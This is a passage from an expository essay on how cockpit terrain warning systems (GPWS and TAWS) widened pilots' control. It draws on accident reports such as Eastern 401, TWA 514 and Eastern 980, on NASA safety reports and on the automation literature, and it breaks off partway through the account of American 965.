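# Automation that widened operator control: terrain warnings and other alerting systems

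## How a machine can add to or take from an operator's control

A terrain warning system is a cockpit device that sounds an alarm when an aircraft is about to fly into the ground. It does not move the controls, so avoiding the crash is still up to the pilots. The United States began to require the device on large airliners in 1974, and such crashes became much rarer in the years that followed, though other things about flying changed too. The machine apparently took on more of the work and left the pilots with more control, which does not fit easily with the common view that people steadily give up control to their machines.

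Aviation people call these crashes controlled flight into terrain, or CFIT (pronounced "see-fit"). The crew unintentionally flies an airworthy aircraft that is responding normally to its controls into ground, water or an obstacle. *Installation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS) Approved for Part 23* (2000), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide to fitting the equipment in smaller airplanes, includes in its definition that the crew lacks "sufficient or timely" awareness to prevent the crash.

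The word "controlled" in "controlled flight into terrain" is a little misleading, because it means only that the aircraft works and the crew is in charge of it. Operator control, in the fuller sense used here, is the operator's ability to bring about the outcome they intend. That takes timely knowledge, a workable action and the authority to take it. A crew descending through cloud towards a ridge is able to pull up and has the authority to do so, but their flying skill won't help them avoid the ridge if they don't know it is there. A device that warns them early enough for the climb to work can let them avoid it without doing any of the flying.

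### The worry about automation

Most of the classic writing on automation is about control that operators lose. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, gave this worry its best-known form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers think the operator unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also get worse at taking over, because manual skills decay without use and because someone who has not been running the process has no up-to-date picture of it in their head. Manual operators, she noted, would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get that picture. Operators of automated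 plants have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. In a later tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited her paper by November 2016.

The crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is a standard example of how this goes wrong in a cockpit. On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011, a wide-body jet the airline had received four months earlier, was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard when the green light for the nose landing gear failed to come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973) gives the sequence almost second by second. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, and the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The two of them then worked on the light, whose lens assembly had jammed,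 while the captain sent the second officer below the flight deck to look at the gear.

A little under five minutes before the crash, as the captain spoke to the second officer, the flight recorder showed a slight downward jolt. The Board thought the captain might have pushed on the control wheel as he turned. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two autopilot computers was in use, would switch off the altitude hold. The rest of the autopilot stayed on in a mode called control wheel steering, which holds the nose at its current angle but lets a pilot change it with light pressure on the wheel. Normally, a small light would go out and the letters "ALT" would disappear from the pilots' panels when this happened. Later one or both pilots eased back the throttles, probably to adjust the speed and probably trusting the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet, and the aircraft began to sink.

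Ninety-four seconds before impact, a half-second chime signaled an altitude deviation of 250 feet. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned it, and the Board found that the crew did not hear it. About a minute later, a Miami controller saw an altitude reading of 900 feet on his radar display. He knew that such readings could be wrong for a sweep or two, so he asked how things were "comin' along out there", and the crew answered that they would like to turn back. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The control columns were in the nose-up position when the aircraft hit the Everglades. The crash killed ninety-nine people, and two more later died of their injuries.

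Short accounts, such as the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, describe an autopilot that disconnected without the crew noticing. According to the more exact NTSB report, the autopilot was on and working as designed, but in a mode the pilots did not know they had selected. I think this is more troubling for designers than an unnoticed disconnection.

Flight 401 fits about half of Bainbridge's argument. The crew's monitoring failed, and pilots told the Board's hearing that crews depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. But loss of flying skill played no visible part in the accident. The captain had 29,700 hours, and for most of the descent a pull on the column would have been enough to prevent the crash. The pilots were busy with a light whose two bulbs had burned out, rather than drowsy from watching a dull display, and they did not know they were descending. The Board's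 report urged the FAA to speed up a rule, then in preparation, to require ground proximity warnings.

Bainbridge, the best-known critic of automation, would not have objected to alerting systems. She wrote that since people can't watch for rare abnormalities, the job "has to be done by an automatic alarm system", though she immediately asked who would notice if the alarm system broke.

### Two axes

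In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center pointed out that alarms are automation too, because a machine does the monitoring that a person would otherwise do. They drew a diagram with two axes. The horizontal axis is for control functions, such as steering and holding altitude, and runs from manual on the left to automatic on the right. The vertical axis is for monitoring functions and runs from manual at the bottom to automatic at the top. A designer can change the level of automation on either axis without changing it on the other.

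An autopilot with no alarms belongs at the lower right, because the machine flies and the pilot watches it. Wiener and Curry put automatic landing there when the pilots only monitor. A terrain warning in a hand-flown aircraft belongs at the upper left, because the pilot flies and, in their phrase, "the computer is monitoring the operator". Flight 401 was far to the right and near the bottom, since the automatic monitoring of its altitude consisted only of a half-second chime and a radio altimeter tone that began two seconds before impact.

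Their phrase slightly oversimplifies. A terrain warning system measures where the aircraft is going, whether a pilot or the autopilot is steering. When the autopilot is on, the warning system checks another machine's work, and an aircraft with both belongs in the upper right of the diagram. Still, the diagram explains how one kind of automation can repair damage done by another.

Adding more warnings has drawbacks too. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and cautions on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747, and reported that many people in the industry thought pilots could not absorb any more. But they judged the ground proximity warning very favourably overall, despite its frequent false alarms.

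### Capability, authority and the zero-sum view

Zero-sum control is the claim that an operator loses whatever control a machine gains. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of air traffic control, comes close to this claim when it associates higher levels of automation with a "corresponding decrease" in the operator's ability to control or influence the automation. The levels come from a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests a single action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human.

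The Council's sentence is about control over the automation, whereas operator control is about the outcome. Every step up a scale like that therefore looks like a loss for the operator, even when it gives the operator more control over the outcome. A cockpit without a terrain warning system is at level 1, and one with a system that calls for a climb is at roughly level 4. The crew at level 1 does the whole job without help, but it can fly into a hill that a warning would have helped it avoid.

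A machine's capability is what it can detect, compute or do, and its authority is what it may do without the operator acting. An advisory system informs or instructs the operator but has no authority over the controls, while an acting system moves the controls itself under set conditions. Authority comes in degrees. The National Research Council contrasts the Airbus A320, whose crew can override the limits on its manoeuvres only by turning off certain flight control computers, with the Boeing 777, whose "soft" limits the crew can override.

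Giving a machine authority without enough capability is dangerous, as a case in Wiener and Curry illustrates. Some propeller aircraft carry a device that senses a loss of engine power on takeoff and automatically feathers the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the airflow. It is meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. In March 1979, a broken hydraulic hose triggered the device on the right engine of a Swift Aire Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, although that engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also running, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died in the accident.

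### Alerts and their errors

The FAA rule *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) grades cockpit alerts by urgency. A warning is for conditions that need immediate awareness and an immediate response. A caution is for conditions that also need immediate awareness but allow a later response. In terrain systems, a caution normally calls for a correction to the flight path, and a warning calls for immediate escape.

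Alerts can be false, nuisance or missed. A false alert sounds because of bad data, when the aircraft has not crossed the system's threshold for danger. A nuisance alert sounds when the aircraft has crossed the threshold, but during a normal, safe procedure that the system can't distinguish from a dangerous one. A missed alert is one that fails to sound when the danger is real. Wiener and Curry use "false alarm" for unwanted alerts in general, but false and nuisance alerts need different remedies. Better sensors or data prevent false alerts. The crude remedy for nuisance alerts is a less sensitive threshold, which risks more missed alerts. The chime on Flight 401 fits none of these categories, since it was correct and on time but useless. The FAA's rule now requires alerts to be "readily and easily detectable" in all foreseeable operating conditions.

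A false alert can reduce operators' control even when they make every decision and move every control themselves, because it can lead them to an outcome they did not want. In November 1976 a Texas International DC-9 was accelerating for takeoff at Denver, at about 150 knots, when its stall warning began to shake the control column. Airspeed and pitch were normal. Both pilots had met false stall warnings on takeoff before, but, as Wiener and Curry remark, they had little choice but to treat this one as real. They braked, ran off the end of the runway and wrecked much of the aircraft, and some passengers were hurt.

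### What a case has to show

A machine counts as widening an operator's control only if it improves outcomes, as the operator would judge them, and the operator still chooses and performs the action. Hands-off automatic landing doesn't qualify, however safe it is, because the pilot doesn't perform the landing. An alarm that crews have learned to ignore doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't improve outcomes, even though the crew's hands stay on the controls.

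Bainbridge thought it inappropriate for a computer to give instructions to an operator who merely acts as a transducer, a part that turns a signal into a movement, because the computer could just as well drive a more reliable part. A pilot trained to pull up whenever the alarm sounds may be close to a transducer, which makes it hard to say that the pilot chooses. A defender of terrain warnings therefore has to name something that the pilot contributes and a motor would not, such as recognising in clear daylight that an alert is false. The defender can also argue that automation would move the choice to someone else. Wiener and Curry wrote that if a machine had made the decision at Denver, it would have been "in the hands of some distant software designer".

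## The first ground proximity warnings

The L-1011 that crashed in the Everglades carried a radio altimeter, which bounces a radio signal off the surface below and measures the aircraft's height from the echo. An ordinary altimeter uses air pressure to give height above sea level, which doesn't help much if the crew is wrong about how high the ground is. Airlines began using radio altimeters in the late 1960s, and they helped crews judge the last part of a landing. Smithsonian magazine describes the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) as the first additional use found for them.

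Credit for GPWS usually goes to Don Bateman, a Canadian-born engineer. Aviation Week's *C. Donald Bateman* dates his first system to 1969, when he worked at United Controls Corp., a forerunner of Honeywell's avionics business. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame's *C. Donald Bateman*, a run of crashes in the 1960s had led airline owners to look for a way to warn pilots who were too low or approaching a mountain. Bateman led a team, and Flight Safety Australia's obituary, *Don Bateman*, quotes him as saying, "Nothing's done by one person anymore."

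Some of the industry wanted the device before any law required it. *System monitors terrain closure* (1974), a trade notice from the middle of that year, reported that the Scandinavian airline SAS would have the device on the DC-10s it was putting into service in 1975, and that Douglas, which made the aircraft, would offer it as standard.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 was flying from Columbus, Ohio, to Washington National Airport when high crosswinds there stopped all landings. The crew diverted to Dulles. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), a controller cleared the aircraft for the approach to runway 12 when it was at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles out, and gave no altitude restriction. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet.

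The approach chart had a side view, which began only six miles from the airport and gave 1,800 feet, and a map view, which gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a segment further out, before a point called Round Hill. The captain noticed the 3,400 on the way down but decided that it didn't apply, because he was not on that segment and had his clearance. The controller assumed that the crew would fly the approach as charted and look after their own terrain clearance, while the crew assumed that no controller would clear them until they were past the high ground.

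The aircraft descended to about 1,750 feet and hit the western slope of Mount Weather, 25 miles from Dulles, at an elevation of about 1,670 feet. All 92 people on board died. The 727's radio altimeter had a warning horn, which sounded at 500 feet above the ground, seven seconds before impact, and again at 100 feet, with about one second left. Between the two warnings, the captain said, "Get some power on." The Board thought the crew probably could not have reacted any faster.

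The Board also described a gradual change behind the accident. As radar improved, controllers assigned more of the headings and altitudes near airports, and pilots came to know less about the terrain beneath them. The crew of Flight 514 had a working aircraft and full authority to climb, but they didn't know about the terrain in time. They had come to rely on the controller for that information, and he didn't think providing it was his job.

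The crash of TWA Flight 514 probably hurried the US requirement for GPWS along, but the FAA was already preparing a rule when the Board reported on Flight 401 in 1973. The rule came out on 18 December 1974, seventeen days after the TWA crash, and gave the airlines until December 1975 to comply. The Board adopted its report on the crash on 26 November 1975, shortly before that deadline. These dates don't quite fit the usual account, in which the crash produced the requirement. *Legacy of TWA Flight 514* (2025), from the pilots' union ALPA, repeats that account and calls the mandate one of the most significant outcomes of the investigation.

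### From height to time

A horn that sounds at a fixed height is a poor terrain warning, since the same height can mean very different amounts of time. Roughly:

time left = height above ground ÷ rate at which that height is shrinking

Flight 514's height above ground fell by 400 feet in the six seconds between the two soundings of its horn, a rate of about 4,000 feet per minute. At that rate, an aircraft 500 feet above the ground would reach it in seven and a half seconds, close to the seven seconds the crew had. An aircraft on an ordinary final approach over flat ground, descending at about 700 feet per minute, takes more than forty seconds to descend the same 500 feet.

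By then, Flight 514's pressure altitude was holding at around 1,750 feet while the mountain rose underneath it, so an alarm based on the pressure altimeter alone would have detected little change.

The GPWS computer monitors both the radio height and how fast it is changing. If the height is decreasing quickly, the alarm sounds at a greater height. The computer also receives the barometric descent rate, which shows how fast the aircraft is sinking regardless of the terrain below. The positions of the landing gear and flaps indicate whether the crew means to land. If the runway has an instrument landing system, the computer also receives the aircraft's deviation from the glideslope, a radio beam that marks the correct slope down to the runway.

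The system uses these inputs to check for five dangerous conditions, known as modes. *Investigation of Controlled Flight into Terrain* (Phillips, 1999), a study for the FAA, lists the same five. The spoken warnings below come from the developed system; some early units used blunter wording.

| Mode | What the computer checks | An error it can catch | What the crew hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Barometric descent rate against height above ground | Descending too fast near the ground | "Sink rate", then "Pull up" |
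| 2 | How fast the height above ground is shrinking | Flying towards rising terrain, even in level flight | "Terrain", then "Pull up" |
| 3 | Loss of altitude after takeoff or an abandoned landing | Letting the aircraft sink when it should be climbing | "Don't sink" |
| 4 | Height above ground against gear and flap position | Forgetting the gear or flaps, or being low without meaning to land | "Too low", then "gear", "flaps" or "terrain" |
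| 5 | Deviation below the glideslope | Drifting low on final approach | "Glideslope" |

Only the second mode depends much on the shape of the land. The others compare the aircraft's motion or configuration with what a crew would normally want at that height, so they can warn crews who are lost and also crews who know where they are but have made a slip, such as forgetting the flaps.

Flight 514 was the kind of accident that mode 2 addresses. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a later account of the accident, reports that the NTSB thought a system like GPWS would have averted the crash. That is plausible, though none of the 24 findings in the NTSB's report mentions such a system, and how much warning it would have given depended on the slope of the ground.

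### Two blind spots

Phillips calls the GPWS warning a "last-ditch" measure and puts the usual time between warning and impact at thirty seconds or less. The time could be much shorter over steep ground, because a radio altimeter measures height above the ground directly below the aircraft and does not detect a mountain a mile ahead.

Phillips's reconstruction of a 1985 crash in Bolivia allows a rough estimate of the warning time a radio altimeter could provide. Eastern Airlines Flight 980, another Boeing 727, flew into Mount Illimani at 19,600 feet on its way to La Paz, killing all 29 people on board. Phillips had no flight recorder data, so he plotted the likely track on a map and tabulated the ground elevation below it. Just over a nautical mile before impact, the aircraft was more than 3,700 feet above the ground. Airliners' radio altimeters typically start reading at about 2,500 feet.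 By his figures, Flight 980 came that close to the ground only in its last nautical mile, a distance that takes twelve seconds to fly at 300 knots. In that time, the computer has to detect that the ground is getting closer, the crew has to hear and believe the alarm, and the aircraft has to climb in thin air faster than the mountainside rises.

The other blind spot came from a deliberate choice. Every landing is a descent towards the ground, and a system that gave a warning each time would be useless. The first systems held no record of where the runways were, so their designers used the landing gear and flaps to infer whether the crew intended to land. As the crew extended them, the system suppressed some of its alerts. It therefore could not distinguish a properly configured aircraft descending steadily towards a hillside from one about to land.

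The glideslope mode covers part of this gap, but only if there is a glideslope signal. Non-precision approaches, which guide the pilot left and right but not up and down, don't have one. Phillips points out that an aircraft on a stable non-precision approach, configured for landing, could come down somewhere other than a runway without any GPWS alert. Flight 514 was also flying a non-precision approach. It was still fast and far from the airport when it crashed, but if the crew had made a similar mistake with gear and flaps down, GPWS might not have alerted them.

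At first, the system was weakest over steep mountains and on the approaches that gave pilots the least guidance on height. Designers later addressed both weaknesses by adding a terrain database.

### What pilots told NASA

About six weeks before the TWA crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same early descent to 1,800 feet on the same approach. They landed safely and later realized their mistake, but the airline warned only its own pilots. According to the FAA, this was one reason for creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, and pilots and controllers can report mistakes to it without the FAA using their reports to punish them.

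The reports then became some of the first evidence on whether GPWS worked. In *An Investigation of Reports of Controlled Flight Toward Terrain (CFTT)*, Porter and Loomis (1981) searched about 23,000 of them, from July 1976 to October 1980. They found 383 reports of 363 events or hazards, excluded cases such as wind shear and reckless low flying, and kept 258.

Automated systems gave the first warning in 18 serious incidents. GPWS did so in ten, and the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, a radar system that alerts the controller when an aircraft is too low, did so in the other eight. Porter and Loomis judged that in six of the 18 incidents, the automated warning was apparently the only one and disaster would have followed without it. They credited three of these to each system, so the study contains only three likely saves by GPWS in four years of flying.

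One report describes an aircraft flying at 11,000 feet, the altitude the controller had assigned, when a red light came on and the crew heard "Whoop-whoop, pull up". The radio altimeter was already passing 2,500 feet and dropping fast. The crew added power and raised the nose, and the reading fell to 800 feet before it started to rise. Unusually low pressure aloft had left the aircraft 1,400 feet lower than its pressure altimeter showed, in an area where the minimum altitude allowed a margin of only 1,000 feet. The assigned altitude should have been safe, and the crew could not have detected the error by reading the pressure altimeter more carefully. GPWS alerted the pilots to the danger and they flew the recovery themselves, which makes this one of the clearest examples in the study of a machine adding to operator control.

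Controllers made about two-thirds of the human errors that Porter and Loomis counted, most often by directing an aircraft below the minimum altitude for radar guidance. Pilots' charts generally didn't show those minimums, so when a controller assigned an altitude lower than the chart's, pilots had to trust that it was safe. The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) gave them a check on the controller that didn't depend on the chart or the radio.

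The study also fits what Phillips wrote about the second blind spot. It includes five cases in which airline crews got too low on non-precision approaches, and none of the accounts mentions a GPWS alert. In one, a large four-engine transport reportedly missed a historical society's building by about 100 feet. The controllers' altitude alert had failed, but a controller happened to notice the reading and got a message to the crew in time. By contrast, GPWS alerts appear in three of the nine cases on approaches with a glideslope. The numbers are very small, and some alerts may have sounded without being mentioned in the reports.

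Voluntary reports are good evidence that something can happen and of how it happens. If a crew hears an alarm in cloud, climbs, and later finds the peak on a map, one honest account is enough to show that the device can work. The reports can't show how often it works, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported. The yearly totals are also an unreliable measure of danger. The number of terrain reports peaked in early 1978, and Porter and Loomis could find no obvious reason.

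The database is also biased in the device's favour. Crews who die don't file reports, so warnings that came too late are usually missing from it. Calling an incident a "save" means guessing what would have happened without the alarm. Porter and Loomis considered their count of six conservative, since they often couldn't tell how serious an incident had been. They may be right, but that is their judgement. Accident counts are a better way to estimate how many crashes GPWS prevented, though they have problems too.

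### The dispute over false alarms

Many pilots disliked the system. One wrote to NASA that GPWS was "much more likely to cause an accident than it is to prevent one". Porter and Loomis found 29 reports of alarms that the reporter thought false or inappropriate. Of these, 17 involved GPWS and the other 12 involved only the controllers' alert. Fifteen of the reporters complained of distraction and loss of confidence. Four worried that an unnecessary pull-up would take them into another aircraft.

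In two of the cases, the warnings interfered with the crew's work. In 1976 an airline crew with a flap problem was making a controlled approach with the flaps only partly down. About two miles from the runway, the system sounded a "pull up" warning so loud that they could no longer hear one another's speed and height calls or the tower. In the other case, a false warning just before landing in gusty wind distracted the crew, and the aircraft lost a dangerous amount of airspeed.

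Most of the trouble seems to have come from nuisance alerts rather than faults. One airline pilot got an alarm while crossing a ridge in clear daylight with 1,500 feet to spare, which was legal under radar guidance. The distance to the ground was shrinking quickly, but the pilot could see there was no danger. Porter and Loomis accepted that controllers' normal practice over hilly country would routinely set off GPWS, and that frequent unwanted alarms reduce trust.

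Two reports of the same mistake show how false warnings affected pilots' trust. In both, the crew had the wrong flap setting for landing and got a correct GPWS warning. One pilot took it for a false alarm because the approach lights beside the runway showed a normal slope. In the other crew, the captain recognised the problem at 500 feet, set the flaps and landed normally. Pilots can apply judgement that the computer lacks, but if they have learned to expect false warnings, they will sometimes dismiss a correct one.

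*The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982), a follow-up by the same pair, concluded that false and nuisance alarms were continuing but that there was no evidence that they had caused an accident. It credited the systems' success partly to sensible trigger settings and partly to the "tenacity" of the alarms, especially those of GPWS. That tenacity also makes false alarms hard to ignore, which makes it harder to please pilots.

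Complaints to NASA about GPWS fell from five in the second half of 1976 to one in the first ten months of 1980, though they rose in 1978. Better equipment may explain some of the decline. But terrain reports of all kinds were less common in 1979 and 1980, and pilots may have grown tired of submitting them.

The design improved. The 1976 crew with the flap problem heard only an order to pull up, whereas "Too low, flaps" identifies what triggered the alert, so a crew can judge it in a second or two. According to the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Bateman's team also found more sophisticated ways to determine the distance to threatening terrain. Still, a computer with data only on the ground directly below can't reliably distinguish a ridge that the aircraft will clear from one that it will hit. The engineers had to add a terrain map to the computer to get both fewer false alarms and earlier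 warnings.

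## Terrain databases and warnings that look ahead

A computer needs the aircraft's position to use a terrain map. In the 1970s, airliners had no compact way to store such a map and no cheap, precise way to fix their position on it. Phillips credits the later change to small, inexpensive computer memory and receivers for the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American network of navigation satellites. Don Bateman's company combined them in the enhanced ground proximity warning system (EGPWS), which appeared in 1996, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA). Regulators use the name terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which also covers other makers' equipment.

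On airliners, TAWS keeps all five GPWS modes and adds functions that depend on stored data. It still leaves the controls to the pilots.

### From position to alert

According to *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), a guide from IATA, the airlines' trade association, the EGPWS computer receives the aircraft's position, altitude, ground speed, vertical speed, deviation from the glideslope and attitude (the angle of the nose and wings). The position ideally comes from GPS but can also come from the flight management system, the computer that steers the aircraft along its programmed route.

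The computer compares these inputs with three databases. The terrain database covers the whole world in varying detail. The obstacle database lists known structures at least 100 feet high, and the runway database lists runways at least 3,500 feet long, or 2,000 feet in some models.

From the aircraft's position and motion, the computer continuously works out two envelopes, which are regions of air around the path the aircraft is about to fly. If stored terrain or an obstacle intrudes into the caution envelope, the crew hears "Caution, terrain". If it intrudes into the warning envelope, they hear "Terrain, terrain, pull up". In the version that the FAA approved first, the caution comes about 60 seconds before a possible impact and the warning about 30 seconds before. The distance ahead at which an alert sounds is then roughly:

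look-ahead distance = speed over the ground × time before impact

An aircraft at 300 knots covers five nautical miles a minute, so the caution comes about five miles from the terrain and the warning about two and a half.

The database would allow much earlier alerts than these. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (1998), the proposal that led to the US mandate, explains why the manufacturer didn't use them. Aircraft often point at high ground before a planned turn or climb, so looking further ahead produces more nuisance alerts. Crews who hear too many start to ignore the alarm or feel tempted to disable it. The FAA therefore wanted alerts to come as late as possible while still leaving enough time to escape. It put the average combined reaction time of pilot and aircraft at 12 to 15 seconds and expected every manufacturer to provide at least 20 seconds of warning.

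Stored data also brought a new kind of error. A radio altimeter measures height above the actual ground, whereas a terrain database gives the recorded ground height at the aircraft's estimated position. If that position is wrong, the computer checks the wrong terrain. Honeywell analysed records from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012, and IATA published the results without checking them independently. Missing destination runways in the database caused 44 per cent of the alerts from the database functions. The runways were often missing because the airline hadn't installed the latest update. The computer had no record of a runway ahead, so it treated a normal landing as a descent into the ground. Real premature descents, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle, caused only about 2 per cent of the alerts.

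Updating the database easily fixes those false alerts, since Honeywell issues a new one every 56 days. The opposite error, a hill missing from the database, is more dangerous because the crew gets no look-ahead warning. The pilots' union ALPA asked the FAA to require a backup that didn't depend on the map, such as the radio altimeter, and the FAA did so for airliners. If the map is wrong, the old GPWS modes can still detect the ground getting closer beneath the aircraft.

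### Near the runway

GPWS relied only on the positions of the landing gear and flaps to detect that a crew meant to land. With a runway database, the computer can check whether there is a runway nearby. It calculates a terrain clearance floor, a minimum height above the ground that increases with distance from the nearest runway. If the radio altimeter shows the aircraft below this floor, the crew hears "Too low, terrain", regardless of gear and flap position.

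A second floor uses height above the runway instead of height above the ground. This matters when a runway sits on a plateau, since an aircraft approaching over the valley could be well above the ground and still be lower than the runway.

Both floors depend on the choice of runway. The FAA's proposal described a floor around the "intended" runway, but the Aerospace Industries Association pointed out that EGPWS could not detect which runway a crew intended to use and instead used the closest one. The FAA accepted the correction in its final rule, *Terrain Awareness and Warning System* (2000), but saw no danger in using the closest runway. It reasoned that the floor would switch to the right runway in time as the aircraft approached, and that an alert near the wrong runway would still mean the aircraft was too close to the ground.

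The computer also needs a reliable altitude to compare with the terrain map. An altimeter can be badly wrong, as it was for the crew in the NASA reports who found themselves 1,400 feet lower than theirs showed. EGPWS therefore calculates what Honeywell calls geometric altitude, which combines a corrected pressure altitude with GPS altitude, the radio altimeter reading and the stored elevations of terrain and runways. This reduces errors from extreme temperatures, unusual pressure and wrongly set altimeters.

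Phillips describes an accident that involved both low flight on a non-precision approach and a bad altimeter reading. In November 1995, American Airlines Flight 1572, an MD-83, was approaching Windsor Locks, Connecticut, at night as a powerful cold front passed and the air pressure dropped. The crew's altimeter setting was out of date, so the altimeters read too high. The aircraft was about 300 feet below the minimum for that part of the approach when the first officer spoke up. GPWS then called "Sink rate", and four seconds later the aircraft hit trees on a ridge two and a half miles from the runway. One engine failed and the other was damaged, but the crew stretched the glide to the airport and only one passenger was hurt. Geometric altitude and the clearance floor address the two errors in that approach, though Phillips doesn't calculate how much earlier they would have triggered an alert.

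### Eastern 980 with a terrain database

The crash of Eastern 980 on Mount Illimani in Bolivia illustrates the value of a longer look ahead. The crew had reported passing a point 55 nautical miles southeast of La Paz at 25,000 feet, and the controller had cleared them to descend to 18,000. The aircraft then strayed well off its airway, possibly because the crew was avoiding weather, and hit the mountain in the dark in a shallow descent.

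Nobody recovered data from the flight recorders. A climbing expedition reached the wreckage that summer but turned back because of bad weather and altitude sickness. The flight path is therefore Phillips's estimate, with altitudes interpolated linearly between known points. He gives no speed or range for the radio altimeter, so the figures below are based on the earlier assumptions of 300 knots and 2,500 feet. The mountain reaches 21,000 feet about three-quarters of a mile beyond the point of impact, so the last two columns show the average climb rate needed to reach that height in time.

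| First possible alert | Distance to impact | Time to impact | Height above ground | Climb needed if it starts at once | Climb needed if it starts 12 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground comes within radio altimeter range | 0.9 miles | 11 seconds | 2,500 feet | 4,100 feet per minute | Too late |
| TAWS warning | 2.5 miles | 30 seconds | 7,000 feet | 1,900 feet per minute | 2,900 feet per minute |
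| TAWS caution | 5 miles | 60 seconds | 10,500 feet | 1,000 feet per minute | 1,250 feet per minute |

The first row is too favorable to GPWS, because the computer would have needed some of the eleven seconds before sounding the alarm. Even if the alarm had sounded and the crew had responded instantly, they would have needed a climb far steeper than a loaded airliner can sustain in such thin air. If the crew had taken even the FAA's lower figure for reaction time, the aircraft would have hit the mountain before it began to climb.

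The caution, by contrast, comes while the aircraft is still more than 10,000 feet above the ground, too high for a radio altimeter to detect anything. A crew that took 12 seconds to react could still clear the summit with a modest climb. If they took as long to react to the 30-second warning, they would need to climb at 2,900 feet per minute, which at that altitude they could perhaps manage only by trading speed for height. On these numbers, a crew that ignored the caution and waited for "pull up" would lose most of the benefit of the new system.

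A higher speed would widen the gap between the two systems. At 360 knots, the eleven seconds of warning from the radio altimeter would shrink to nine, because the shape of the mountain fixes where the altimeter detects it. The look-ahead envelope grows with speed, so a 60-second caution would still come 60 seconds ahead, at a distance of six miles.

The comparison works only if the computer has the right position. Eastern 980 was far from its planned route, and no airliner navigated by GPS in 1985. If the aircraft's navigation equipment had given the wrong position, a terrain database relying on it would have misplaced the mountain relative to the aircraft.

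### The display and the warning

TAWS can also draw the surrounding terrain on a cockpit screen. It colours the land by its height relative to the aircraft, with red for the most dangerous terrain, yellow for caution and green for safe clearance. The FAA accepted these three colours because the weather radar screens already in cockpits could show them.

The display and the warning support different decisions. At 300 knots, Eastern 980 would have taken about seven minutes to fly straight from its last reported position to the mountain. If a display had shown a red patch across its path during that time, the crew could have turned back to the airway, stopped the descent or asked the controller about their clearance. By the time the warning sounds, the crew's only choice is to climb. IATA's procedure is to disconnect the autopilot, apply maximum thrust and pull the nose up smoothly but aggressively,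 close to the point where the stall warning begins. The crew then keeps climbing until the warning stops and the flight is safe. They turn while climbing only if they can see out or have good reason to think a turn is safer.

At night or in cloud, IATA wants crews to start the procedure at the caution, without stopping to diagnose it. In daylight and clear air, they may correct the flight path more gently until the alert stops. Pilots' judgement is therefore most useful when they can see. Bainbridge's objection to operators merely turning signals into movements applies quite well to a pull-up in cloud, but hardly applies to a crew that sees high ground on the screen and changes its plan.

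People disagreed over whether the terrain display or the alerts would save more lives. Researchers at the Volpe Center, a US Department of Transportation research centre, studied past accidents and argued that crews with a continuous terrain display would have avoided them well before any alert. ALPA agreed and called the display the most important function. The FAA replied in 1998 that no pilot watches one instrument all the time, so the alerts had to provide the final margin of safety.

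In its final rule in 2000, the FAA argued both for and against the value of the display. It repeated the Volpe view that the display may matter more than the alerts, and required one on airliners. A few pages later, it excused smaller aircraft from the requirement on the grounds that "the display itself does not save lives". The real reason seems to have been cost, since the FAA also says in that passage that a display could be ruinously expensive for some owners of small, older aircraft. Cost is a respectable reason for the exemption, but it isn't evidence that the display is useless.

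Many crews apparently flew with the terrain display off. In 65 per cent of the terrain alerts in Honeywell's records, neither pilot had selected it beforehand, and both had in only 2 per cent. The records can't be used to measure how many dangerous approaches the display prevented, because a crew that saw the terrain early and steered away would not have set off an alert. But most of the alerts came from bad data rather than danger, so the records probably give a fair picture of ordinary habits. The display often shares a screen with other information, such as the weather, and the FAA did not require crews to keep it on.

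The display also tempts pilots to navigate by it, which it was not designed for. The Volpe researchers feared that pilots would steer between the red patches, and the FAA wanted training to discourage this. The NTSB answered that training shouldn't have to make up for a weak design, and asked for thorough testing of how people used the equipment.

### American 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757, was flying from Miami to Cali, a Colombian city in a long valley between two mountain ridges. The crew expected to fly past the airport, turn around and land towards the north. Because the wind was calm, the controller offered a straight-in approach from the north instead. The first officer said they would have to scramble to get down but could do it, and the captain accepted.

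According to Phillips, the captain then extended the speedbrakes, panels on top of the wings that reduce lift and add drag, to lose height quickly. He also wanted to fly directly to Rozo, a radio beacon near the airport, so he typed "R" into the flight management computer, which listed beacons under that letter, closest first. He picked the top one without checking its position. Rozo was not on the list, and he had selected Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá, 130 miles away.

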